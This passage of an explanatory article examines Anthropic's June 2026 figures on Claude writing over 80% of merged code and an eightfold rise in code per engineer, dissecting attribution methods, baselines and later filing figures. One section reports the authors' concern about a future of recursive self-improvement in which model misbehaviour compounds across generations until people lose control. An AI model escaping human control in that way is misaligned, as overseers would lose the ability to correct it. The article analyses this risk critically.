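# Anthropic's June 2026 figures on how much of its code Claude writes

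## What Anthropic published in June 2026

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text and can hold a conversation, write prose and write computer code. On 4 June 2026 the company's research institute published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far Claude had taken over the work of building new versions of Claude. According to the report, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic offered both figures as evidence that AI is already speeding up the development of AI. How far they support that claim depends on what each figure counts and on what else is needed to turn code into a better model.

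### The company, its models and its coding agent

Anthropic began work in 2021 and is based in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, founded it with five others. It is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

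Claude comes in numbered versions and several sizes, with names such as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The strongest model in the June report was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used before anyone outside the company did. It broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, a model two months older, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It was also unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, so Anthropic limited its release. In April 2026, selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access through a cybersecurity program called Project Glasswing. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released such models. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Sonnet 5.5 in September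 and Haiku 5.5 in October, so the June figures describe an earlier generation.

The 80% share and the eightfold rise both count only code that engineers have merged into the shared codebase, the source files from which a company's products and internal tools run. An engineer who wants to change something drafts the change on a separate copy and runs tests, which are automated checks that the program still behaves as it should. They then submit the draft as a proposed change, and colleagues read it, ask for corrections, and approve it or send it back. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. After approval, the engineer merges the change, and the new code can go into production, the version that people use. Engineers and Claude also write a good deal of code that is never merged, such as throwaway scripts,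 experiments and abandoned drafts.

In the chatbot years, from about 2023, people at Anthropic had Claude generate short snippets, which they copied into a text editor. Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025, made this copying unnecessary. According to Anthropic's *Overview* of the tool, it reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. Such software is called a coding agent because it carries out a task in many steps of its own instead of returning a single answer. In an example much like one in Anthropic's documentation, a developer asks Claude to fix a bug in a login system. Claude searches for the relevant files, edits several of them together and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error, changes the code and runs the tests again until they pass. If the developer wants, it also commits the changes (records them in the project's history).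 By mid-2026, agents at Anthropic could also hand hours of work to other agents.

### Where the report came from

The Anthropic Institute, a unit of the company that studies the effects and risks of AI, published the figures. Anthropic announced the Institute on 11 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). It combined three existing research teams: the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, Societal Impacts, and Economic Research. It started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic presents the Institute's position inside the company as its main advantage, because it gives access to information that only the builders of frontier (most advanced) AI systems have. It also means that the Institute's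 staff are reporting on their own employer's progress.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote the report. Clark co-founded Anthropic and is its Head of Public Benefit. Quartz (2026) called Favaro the leader of the Institute, but Clark leads it according to Anthropic's launch page. Brian Calvert and Jun Shern Chan collected the data behind the charts.

The questions go back at least to May, when the Institute published a research agenda. One item, which TechRadar quoted, was how to "measure the aggregate speed of AI research and development", and whether such measures could give early warning of AI systems that improve themselves. That same week, Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On the day of the June report, he said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its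 own successors* that the aim was to "give people a sense of what's coming". He also wanted lawmakers to know about the subject before they began to hear of it in earnest.

### What kind of evidence it contains

The first of the report's two kinds of evidence is public benchmarks, standard tests on which anyone can compare models. The most prominent comes from METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic reports that this length had been doubling about every four months, faster than the earlier trend of every seven months. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve-hour tasks a year after that. METR put Mythos Preview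 at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its set of tasks could measure.

Two other benchmarks are closer to the daily work of an AI company. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real codebase and bug report and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In CORE-Bench, the model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

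Benchmarks of this sort are evidence of what a model can do on a set task, but they can't be used to tell whether a company that uses the model develops AI any faster. Favaro and Clark use Anthropic's own records to address that question, including counts of merged code, a staff poll, logs of Claude Code sessions and tests that Anthropic repeats on each new model. Much of this material had not been published before. They also quote anonymous employees, one of whom wrote that "it's now been ~5 months since I last wrote any code myself".

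Favaro and Clark divide the building of a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Within each, they distinguish tasks by how much someone else has already decided. A new employee might be told to fix an export button. A more experienced one might be told that the network slows down under heavy load and have to work out how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Favaro and Clark say that in engineering, people still give Claude the goal but no longer need to give it the method. In research, they say, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. They report large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals in both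 areas.

### The main internal figures

| Figure | Date | What it is a figure of |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | May 2026 | Share of lines merged into Anthropic's codebase that the company attributes to Claude |
| 8 times | Second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |
| About 4 times | March 2026 | Median estimate, in a poll of 130 people on research teams, of their output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI model at all |
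| 76% | May 2026 | Success rate of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks |
| About 52 times | April 2026 | Average speedup that Mythos Preview achieved on code that trains a small AI model |
| 64% | April 2026 | Share of 129 selected moments in research sessions where Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher had taken |

Anthropic arrived at these numbers in different ways. Only the 80% and the eightfold rise come from counting lines in the codebase, and the 80% also depends on attribution, Anthropic's record of which merged lines it credits to Claude. The fourfold figure is an estimate of uplift, meaning how many times more work a person does with AI than without it, and the people doing the work supplied that estimate. For the 76% and the 64%, Anthropic used an AI judge, a Claude model that graded Claude's work. The 52-fold figure is a timed result on a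 fixed exercise. The numbers have also changed since June. In late October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the share at 90% in its headline.

### Recursive self-improvement and three possible futures

These figures bear on what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people, and that successor could then build the next. Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write much of the code for the next Claude, but people still choose the goals and judge the results. "We are not there yet," Favaro and Clark wrote. They added that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Their timeline of how work at Anthropic has changed gives the date "20XX?" for the stage at which Claude builds and trains models by itself.

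Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. Growth that looks exponential may turn out to be an S-curve and flatten, more computing power and data may not be able to produce a great researcher's judgment, or chips or electricity could run short. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely, since every capability they can measure has kept rising, and they expect major changes in the world even if models stay at their present level. In the second, AI companies keep gaining efficiency while people still set the direction of research and judge the results. An organization of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark believed Anthropic was probably heading toward this future, but that the gains would be limited by the parts of the process that stay slow, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Human review of code had already become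 one of those parts at Anthropic. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, the pace would depend on the supply of computing power or on how fast AI systems find more efficient methods, and people would mostly oversee and verify. Favaro and Clark are least sure what would happen in this future to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Capable models might solve it, or the occasional misbehavior of today's models could compound as each one builds the next, "until we lose control of them".

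### The proposal for a pause

Favaro and Clark argue that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or ..." the development of frontier AI, so that institutions and alignment research could keep up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described this as urging an industrywide pause, which is stronger than the text. Anthropic asked for the means to make a pause possible, and expected to slow down or stop if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That condition is hard to meet because several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what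 triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a sign that verification can work, but concede that such arrangements took decades to build. One company could pause by itself at once, but in their view this would mostly change who is in front. They promised research and talks with policymakers, other AI companies and civil society. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that Anthropic was not specific about what it would do, and that OpenAI, its main rival, had argued for a different approach in a report one day earlier.

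### The stock market filings

On 1 June, three days before the report appeared, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. A company files an S-1 before it sells shares to the public, and a confidential draft lets the regulator review it before the public filing. Anthropic had not yet set a price or a number of shares, and said the step gave it the option to go public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted how close the dates were and reported that skeptics could read such warnings as business strategy.

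Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. The first amended version, or S-1/A, followed on 2 November and added third-quarter results. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it also added new wording on how soon AI might dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic announced a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. The registration took effect on 18 November. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. None of these steps amounts to an official check on the company's numbers, and the cover of the S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus.

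## What the 80 percent share counts

Anthropic defines the 80% figure in a footnote to the June report. It is the share of lines merged to production in May 2026 that the company can attribute to Claude. As a fraction:

Share = merged lines credited to Claude ÷ all merged lines

The numerator is the number of lines that reached production and that Anthropic's records link to Claude. The denominator is the number of all merged lines, including those people typed, those other software generated, and any that Claude wrote but the records missed. Before the research preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

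The 80% figure is Claude's share of newly merged code, not of the whole codebase. Suppose people had written a million lines by the end of 2024, and Anthropic then merged 10,000 more, 8,000 of them written by Claude. Claude would have written 80% of the new code but less than 1% of the codebase.

### How a line gets credited to Claude

Nobody can reliably tell from a finished line of code whether a person or a model wrote it, so a figure like this one depends on records made when the code was written. Claude Code gives its customers two kinds of such records.

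The simpler kind is a tag, a line that Claude Code adds by default when it commits a change, naming Claude as co-author and the model in use. It also adds a note to the description of the proposed change. Users can reword both or switch them off, according to Anthropic's settings documentation. The tag covers the whole commit, so if Claude writes 60 lines and an engineer adds 40 before the commit, all 100 get the same tag.

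The other kind works line by line. Customers on Anthropic's business plans can turn on a dashboard that estimates how much of their merged code came from Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a customer's team merges a change, the software extracts the added lines and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files from 21 days before the merge to two days after it. It then compares the merged lines with what Claude produced in those sessions, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. It doesn't attribute code to Claude if a developer has changed it by more than 20%. The count also leaves out empty lines, lines with only brackets, and files that other software generated. Anthropic describes the result as a deliberate underestimate.

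Anthropic has not disclosed whether its figure rests on either method. It mentions an "attribution pipeline" but does not explain how it works. Unlike the dashboard, the internal measure keeps generated files in the denominator. Anthropic also does not give the exact percentage behind "more than 80%", the number of lines, the projects it counted, or the rule for a line that Claude drafted and a person then changed. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* called for an official figure, with specifics on how Anthropic measured it and what it included. The footnote covers what the figure includes but omits most of the method, so an outsider cannot recompute the share.

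### Why Anthropic calls the figure conservative

Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking the true share is higher. The first is that its attribution has gaps. If Claude wrote a line but no record shows it, the line counts toward the total but not toward Claude's share. This might happen, for instance, when an engineer copies code from a chat window or turns off the tags.

The second reason is that some of the code comes from neither Claude nor a person. Many programs come with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every outside library the program uses. A tool called a package manager writes this file, which can run to thousands of lines. Anthropic does not credit such lines to Claude, so people did not type all of the remaining 20% or so.

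Anthropic has not quantified either effect, but a hypothetical example shows how they could change the share. In this example, 800 of 1,000 merged lines are credited to Claude. Of the other 200, Claude wrote 40 without leaving a record, a package manager generated 60, and people typed 100. Claude therefore wrote 840 of the 940 lines written by either Claude or a person, or 89%.

The second reason is weaker than the first. Anthropic says that the uncredited lines include generated code, but it doesn't say that the credited lines exclude it. If Claude adds a library to a program and commits the new lock file, a record based on commit tags would count thousands of lines generated by the package manager as Claude's, which would raise the share.

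### What could make the share too high

A line Claude writes counts the same no matter how much of the thinking behind it a person did. An engineer can tell Claude to rename a variable in forty files, or describe a function step by step so that Claude only has to type it. Under the dashboard's 20% rule, Claude can also keep the credit for code that a person has edited lightly, even if the edit determines whether the program works. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", for example, can fix a program by adding a single character.

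Claude may also use more lines than a person would for the same job. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, reports that the ten developers who had both kinds of task added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). If the middle estimate of 1.83 held at Anthropic, 80 lines from Claude would do the work of about 44 from a person, and Claude's share of what the new code does would be about 69% rather than 80%. This is a rough guide at best, because the sample was tiny, the models were much older than Mythos Preview, and Kwa calls the middle estimate "sketchy".

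The 80% share can also include code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Redwood Research argues that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of very low-value code, which raises the AI share a lot and useful output only a little. If an engineer keeps typing 100 lines a week while Claude adds 400 lines of charts and convenience tools, Claude's share rises from nothing to 80%. One reader of the post objected that engineers at good companies answer for the quality of what they submit, so merged code should contain less of this padding. That seems right, and it is a good reason to count merged lines rather than everything Claude produces. But a tool can pass review even if hardly anyone needs it. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened, including exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup, but it doesn't say how many of the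 merged lines come from such work.

The 80% figure is probably too low as an estimate of how much of the new code Claude typed, provided that Anthropic's pipeline works line by line, but it is probably too high as an estimate of how much of the work Claude did.

### The 90% and 100% claims

People at Anthropic had been giving figures for the share of code written by AI for more than a year before the June report. The numbers seem to conflict, mostly because the speakers were counting different things.

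The best known is a forecast Dario Amodei made on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He did not say whose code he meant, or whether it had to be merged to count. In the same answer, he said that the programmer would still need to specify the overall design, work out how the new code fits with other people's, and judge whether the design is secure. Press accounts of the forecast often leave this out.

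Six months later Amodei put the share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei replied that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research checked the claim against his public remarks and against private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI was writing about 50% of merged lines across the company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. It thought the share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if the count also included any code that was at all useful, such as scripts that run once.

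The same difference explains the two numbers in the June report. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, an estimate that Anthropic says includes scripts and experimental code. If Claude wrote 80 of 100 merged lines and all of another 100 lines of throwaway scripts, it would have written 180 of the 200 lines, or 90%. Both figures can be right, but only the 80% refers to code that went into production. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported both and put the larger one in its headline.

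The 100% claim came from Boris Cherny, who heads the team that makes Claude Code. In January 2026 he wrote on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, including small edits. He had submitted 22 proposed changes the day before and 27 the day before that. These figures cover only his own work. Cherny also said that the share was "pretty much 100%" across the company, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quoted a spokesperson who put the share at 70% to 90% company-wide and about 90% for Claude Code's own code.

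Even that range has more than one definition. *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, Anthropic's announcement of the customer dashboard, gives the same 70% to 90% for code written "with Claude Code assistance". Assistance is broader than authorship, because an engineer who types a function and asks Claude to tidy it has had assistance with every line.

Amodei's forecast was far too early for the software industry as a whole, and about a year early for merged code at Anthropic. Redwood estimated that Claude's share of that code was roughly half in the autumn of 2025, and Anthropic's filings put it above 90% for September 2026. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the prediction, which the blogger had saved for its first anniversary, expecting it to look laughable by then. The post instead concluded that Amodei had been wrong only in making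 it sound too simple.

### Why the companies' figures can't be ranked

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's models were authoring or co-authoring about the same percentage of its code as Claude was of Anthropic's. "Co-authoring" could cover a change in which the model wrote most of the lines or only a few. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, which could mean any share above half. It also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

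Nolan also cites two lower figures. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and a study in the journal *Science* put the share at about 29% for Python functions written by US programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Nadella spoke more than a year before Anthropic's May figure, and Anthropic's own share rose from almost nothing to more than 80% in about fifteen months. The *Science* study counted functions instead of lines and covered programmers at large instead of one company's staff.

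Even for one company in one month, the choice of what to count can double the reported AI share. Suppose a team merges ten changes of 1,000 lines each. AI wrote half the lines in eight of the changes and none in the other two. A package manager generated 2,000 of the 6,000 lines that AI did not write. AI also wrote 4,000 lines of scripts that nobody merged.

| What the team counts | Calculation | AI share |
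|---|---|---|
| Merged lines that AI wrote | 4,000 of 10,000 | 40% |
| The same, without generated files | 4,000 of 8,000 | 50% |
| Merged lines plus unmerged scripts | 8,000 of 14,000 | 57% |
| Lines in any change that AI co-authored | 8,000 of 10,000 | 80% |

A company reporting 80% by the last method could be using AI less than one reporting 50% by the first. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have to publish their counting rules before anyone could rank them by how much they use AI.

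### Lines, decisions and labor

Suppose an engineer at a bank wants its website to log out inactive customers. She sets the limit at ten minutes and decides that the bank's server should keep the time, since a customer could tamper with a clock in the browser. She also decides that a half-finished payment form should survive the logout. She chooses tests that check that a customer is still logged in after nine minutes, is logged out after eleven, and finds the form intact on returning. She types the five lines of code that set out these expected results and Claude writes the other 95, so Claude's share of the feature is 95%.

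Claude also made choices, such as how to name things and where to store the form, and some of these may matter. But the engineer decided what the feature would do, how it would resist tampering and what would count as success. There is no agreed way to count decisions, and nothing suggests that Claude's share of them would be near 95% if there were.

The share of lines Claude writes doesn't determine how much labor it saves either. Suppose a feature would take an engineer ten hours by hand: four to decide on the design and tests, five to write and debug the code, and one to check it. With Claude, the writing takes half an hour of her time, but checking takes two hours because she is reading code she didn't write. The job now takes six and a half hours, a saving of 35%. On another feature, the design might take one hour, the writing eight and the checking one. With the same half hour of writing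 and two hours of checking, the total falls to three and a half hours, a saving of 65%, even though Claude could type 95 of 100 lines in both cases.

The share can also understate Claude's contribution. If an engineer spends a morning with Claude tracing the cause of a crash and then types the one-line fix herself, Claude's share of that change is zero.

Amodei has warned against using the share to judge how many engineers a company can do without. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes him as saying that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", who can edit, write the hardest 10% or supervise groups of models. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even a true 90% would make engineers less than twice as productive. It still thought the share of merged lines was worth tracking, because it gives some information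 about automation and is easier to measure than the speed-up. But nobody knew how to convert the share into a speed-up.

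## What the eightfold rise in code per engineer measures

Claude could write 80% of a company's new code without the company producing any more code than before, if engineers simply stopped typing what Claude now types for them. At Anthropic the volume rose as well. The eightfold figure is a ratio of two daily rates:

Rise = lines merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 ÷ lines merged per engineer per day in the baseline years

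The eightfold figure depends on which years form the baseline and who counts as an engineer. It also measures lines of code, and a line merged in 2026 may be worth less than one merged in 2024.

### The quarterly chart

The figure comes from an Anthropic bar chart of code contributed per person in each quarter from Q2 2021 to Q2 2026. The table gives each bar's height as a multiple of the 2021–2024 level.

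| Quarter | Code per person | Change from the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Each quarter to the end of 2024 | About 1 | Roughly none |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.2 | +20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.5 | +25% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.9 | +27% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | +32% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | +132% |
| Second quarter of 2026 (incomplete) | 8 | +38% |

Anthropic states only the last value in its text. Kwa gives the same numbers for the last three quarters. The values for the first three quarters of 2025 are other people's readings of the bars and may be slightly off.

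Anthropic published the chart on 4 June, so the last bar covers at most 65 of the quarter's 91 days. The bar shows a daily rate, so the missing weeks don't lower it by themselves. But if output was still climbing, the rise for the full quarter would be more than eightfold. Kwa calculates that it would be more than tenfold by the end of June if the trend simply continued.

Output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when models began to work by themselves for longer. Anthropic attributes both increases to Claude, and the timing fits this explanation. The four flat years before the climb also support it, because a young company changes its staff, products and tools all the time, and none of those changes had moved the figure.

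For comparison, Anthropic cites GitHub, where developers made roughly one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. The total also depends on how many people and programs use the site, so the increase doesn't establish that commits per person rose, but it suggests that the surge was not limited to Anthropic.

There is less evidence for the second bend than for the first, because only two bars show it and one of them is incomplete. Growth was between 20% and 32% a quarter in 2025, jumped to 132% in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, and then fell to 38%. A single jump in early 2026 fits these numbers about as well as a lasting change of pace.

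### The baseline years

Anthropic describes the eightfold rise in two ways. In the introduction to the June report, it says engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter "on average" as in "2021-2025". Further down, it says "the typical engineer" merges eight times as much per day as in 2024. Kwa describes the chart as a comparison with 2021 through 2024 taken together.

Since output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, it makes almost no difference whether the baseline is 2024 alone or all the years up to then. Including 2025 does make a difference. The chart has 15 quarters at about 1, followed by 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.5. The average of all 19 is:

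(15 × 1 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 1.9 + 2.5) ÷ 19 = 22.1 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.16

Against that baseline, the rise is 8 ÷ 1.16, or about 6.9 times.

This calculation gives every quarter the same weight. Anthropic had far fewer engineers in 2021 than in 2025, so an average over all the days its engineers worked would give more weight to the later, more productive quarters. If half of those days fell in 2025, for example, the baseline would be about 1.39 and the rise would be about 5.8-fold.

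The introduction is most likely worded loosely, with "2021-2025" meaning the years up to the start of 2025. The eightfold figure matches the chart only on that reading. "Per quarter" must also be loose, since the second quarter of 2026 wasn't over on 4 June and had no total yet.

### The average engineer and the typical engineer

The two wordings also differ on whose output rose. The average is total output divided by the number of engineers. A typical engineer is closer to the median, the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by output. If a few engineers run many agents at once, the average can rise much more than the median.

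Suppose ten engineers each merged 100 lines a day in 2024. In 2026, eight of them merge 300 lines a day, and the other two, who keep a dozen agents running, merge 2,800 each. The team's total has risen from 1,000 lines a day to 8,000, so the mean has risen eightfold, while the median has risen threefold.

Some people do work like those two. At Anthropic, for example, Boris Cherny proposed 22 and 27 changes on consecutive days. METR (2026) analyzed coding-agent transcripts and discussed advanced users who have Claude Code start further agent sessions. METR calculated time savings separately for each person on each day, so its data can show whether a few people account for most of the gain. Anthropic has published only the combined figure.

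According to Kwa, the eightfold rise is in total code divided by the number of contributors, not in the median contributor's output. The chart therefore supports saying that output rose eightfold "on average", but not that it did for "the typical engineer". If everyone's output had grown by the same factor, the median would also have risen eightfold. The median could have risen more than the mean if a few prolific programmers wrote most of the code in 2024 and Claude has since helped the others catch up. But agents make it easy for one person to multiply their output many times, so a median rise of less than eightfold seems more likely.

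The calculation may also include more people than the word "engineer" suggests. A note on the chart defines an active contributor as "a distinct author in the trailing twelve months", so someone who merged one small fix eleven months ago counts as much as a full-time programmer. If 100 engineers merge 800 lines a day each, and 20 salespeople start merging 50 lines a day each with Claude's help, the average falls from 800 to 675 although nobody has slowed down. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise without anyone writing more.

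Kwa thinks a shrinking pool of contributors is unlikely to explain the eightfold rise. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR who commented on a draft, was more suspicious about which population the figure covers. Claude makes it easier for people outside engineering to contribute code, which would tend to lower the average, so on this point the eightfold figure is more likely too low than too high.

### Why eight times the lines is not eight times the output

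Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality, but says it still indicates an acceleration. The number of lines can grow faster than what the code accomplishes for several reasons.

To correct for wordier code, Kwa divides the whole eightfold rise by 1.83, the middle estimate of AI's effect on line counts in METR's early-2025 trial, and gets about 4.4. If the correction applies only to the 80% of lines that Anthropic credits to Claude, the result is about 5.1.

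Wordier code can't easily explain why the count kept rising, though. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, and Redwood Research estimates that AI was writing about half of the merged lines that autumn. Correcting Claude's half in the same way reduces 2.5 to about 1.9. By the second quarter of 2026, the corrected figure had risen to 5.1, or 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 3.2 times for the raw count. Wordiness could explain the remaining rise only if the newer models were much wordier than the older ones. Kwa's impression is that they are not, but he warns that code could become more bloated once people no longer have time to read it.

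Tests add lines too. A bug fix might change one character and come with a 40-line test to catch the bug if it returns. The test is useful, but it gives the program no new function, and an engineer in a hurry might not have written it by hand.

Rewrites are a more extreme case. If an engineer has Claude replace a 5,000-line component with a tidier one of 4,000 lines, the engineer merges 4,000 new lines, even though the program does what it did before and is 1,000 lines shorter. Anthropic does not explain how it treats deleted lines.

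Files generated by other software, such as lock files, inflate the rise only if they make up a larger share of merged lines than they used to. If they were 10% of merged lines in 2024 and 30% in 2026, the rest of the code would have grown from 0.9 to 5.6 on the chart's scale, a rise of 6.2 times instead of eight.

The largest correction could come from code that does something new but not very important. Kwa reports that people at METR use AI to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, or a complete reworking of a project's statistical methods for a single check. Kwa estimates that such code is worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

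Minor code must be worth something if engineers spend their time sensibly. Suppose AI lets an engineer write minor tools 25 times as fast as by hand, and she chooses to spend an hour on them instead of writing core code by hand. In that hour she produces minor code that would have taken 25 hours by hand, and she values it at least as much as an hour's worth of core code. Minor code is then worth at least 4% as much as core code that takes as long to write by hand. Counting minor code at a lower value can still shrink the total a lot. If an engineer goes from 100 lines a day to 800, and 500 of those are worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the 800 lines are worth 350 ordinary ones, so her output has risen 3.5-fold rather than eightfold.

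Rush combined two of these corrections, assuming that AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it has very little value. On those assumptions, Anthropic's engineers are producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. Anthropic could replace both assumptions with measurements by checking a sample of its merged changes.

The number of pull requests (proposed changes) that Anthropic's engineers merged grew much less than their lines of code did. *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, Anthropic's announcement of its customer dashboard, reported that they were merging 67% more pull requests per day as more engineers took up Claude Code. It called this an incomplete measure but a close proxy for what engineering teams care about. Lines per person were up 150% by the end of 2025. If the two increases cover roughly the same period, which Anthropic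 doesn't specify, the average change became about 50% longer. Presumably some of the longer changes did more, and others just used more lines to do the same work.

Anthropic also says that it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, and that they produce more code simply because they use AI to write more. This removes one common reason to distrust line counts, which is that programmers paid by the line may pad their code. But the model could still pad code, and people could still write code for other reasons. Kwa lists convenience, company policy and the fact that coding with AI is often fun.

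### The 45-fold figure in the filings

Five months after the June report, Anthropic gave investors much higher figures in its amended S-1 of 2 November, which Europa Press quoted in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. From July through September, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. These figures accompany a warning about how soon AI might dramatically accelerate progress. The 90% figure had already appeared in the first S-1, the source of LeMagIT's October headline.

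| | June report | November filing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share | More than 80% of lines merged to production | More than 90% of contributions to the code |
| Month of the share | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Volume per engineer | 8 times, in lines merged per day | More than 45 times, in average daily volume of code contributed |
| Period of the volume | April to early June at the latest | July through September |
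| Baseline | 2024 in one place, 2021–2025 in another | 2024 |

A rise from 8 to 45 is a 5.6-fold increase in one quarter. The fastest growth on the June chart was 2.3-fold, in the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate the figure would have reached about 19. Starting from Kwa's projection of slightly over ten for the end of June, output would still have had to rise more than fourfold to reach 45.

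Part of the increase may come from newer models and from engineers running more agents for longer. A few very large automated rewrites could also raise the average without changing most engineers' daily work. Or Anthropic may have changed what it counts, for instance by including projects left out of the June figure.

It is unclear from the wording whether the measure changed. The filing is clearer than the June report in comparing averages with averages and using 2024 alone as the baseline, but it is vaguer about the unit. "Contributions" could be lines, commits or proposed changes, and code that an engineer contributes to a codebase may not be the same as lines merged to production. Some of this vagueness may come from the translation into Spanish. A second-quarter figure calculated the same way as the third-quarter one would show how much of the jump was growth. Until Anthropic publishes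 one, it is safer not to treat 45 as a continuation of the June chart.

At 45 times the 2024 level, code per engineer mostly reflects how much code the agents produce under each engineer's direction. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, 45 times as much is 4,500 lines, or more than nine lines a minute throughout an eight-hour day. Nobody types that fast, and few people could read code carefully at that rate.

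### The lines that Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude

The share and the volume can be combined to estimate how many lines per engineer Anthropic does not credit to Claude:

Uncredited lines = total lines × (1 − Claude's share)

In 2024, nearly all lines were uncredited, because Claude's share was still in the low single digits. The later figures below are relative to a 2024 total of 1. The row for autumn 2025 uses Redwood Research's estimate of Claude's share and the chart's values for the third and fourth quarters.

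| Period | Total lines per engineer | Claude's share | Credited to Claude | Uncredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | About 1 |
| Autumn 2025 | 1.9 to 2.5 | About 50% | 0.95 to 1.25 | 0.95 to 1.25 |
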